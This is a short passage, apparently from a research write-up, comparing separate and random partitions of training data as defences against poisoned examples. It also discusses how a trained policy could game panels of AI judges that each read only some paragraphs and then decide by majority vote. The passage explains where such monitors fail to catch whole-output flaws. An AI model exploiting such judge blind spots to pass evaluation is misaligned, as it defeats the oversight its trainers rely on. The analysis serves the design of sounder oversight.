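In results that Wang and colleagues cite, separate groups guaranteed a correct result for more than 46% of images in one dataset and random groups for less than 40%, both with ten bad training examples. The methods also differed in other ways. Random views of an essay would have one advantage in training, because a policy could not predict which paragraphs a judge would read together, but it could still use a trick that works in any paragraph.

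Giving judges overlapping parts also does little to help a panel judge qualities that depend on the whole output if the panel decides by majority. Suppose an essay uses "law" in one sense in paragraph 2 and another in paragraph 9, and 130 judges each read four random paragraphs. On average, only one judge will see both uses. If that judge rejects the essay and the others find nothing wrong, it passes by 129 votes to 1.
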